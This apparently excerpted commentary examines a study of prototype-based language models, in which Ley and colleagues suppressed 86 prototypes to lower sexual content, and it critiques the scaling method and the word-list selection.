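These are prototypes of contexts, not entities. One is active after "San" in place names and favours "Francisco" and "Diego". Another favours "streams" and "rivers" in a passage about water pollution. A sum of several such contexts also differs from one typical bird plus a penguin's deviations. Since the equation holds by design, it is not evidence about ordinary models.

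The design does offer a direct way to change the output. To reduce sexual content, Ley and colleagues searched for prototypes that favoured words on a list and found 86 among 16,384. They generated 50,000 pairs of texts, with and without these prototypes suppressed, and had another language model rate the sexual content from 0 to 2. Suppression lowered the average rating from 0.668 to 0.154 and hardly changed the rating for text quality.

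Ley and colleagues did more than suppress the prototypes, however. They added −5 times each prototype's contribution to the scores. For an active prototype, this leaves −4 times the original contribution, which strongly lowers the scores of the words it used to raise. Deleting the prototype would leave a contribution of zero. The experiment therefore shows that these prototypes can control the output, but not what the model would write without them.

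The word list also selects prototypes for the most recognisable sexual content. Euphemism would be less typical. Its words may not be on the list, and other prototypes, or r, could produce it. Rating euphemistic texts separately would show whether suppressing the 86 prototypes reduces sexual content in general or mainly its usual vocabulary.
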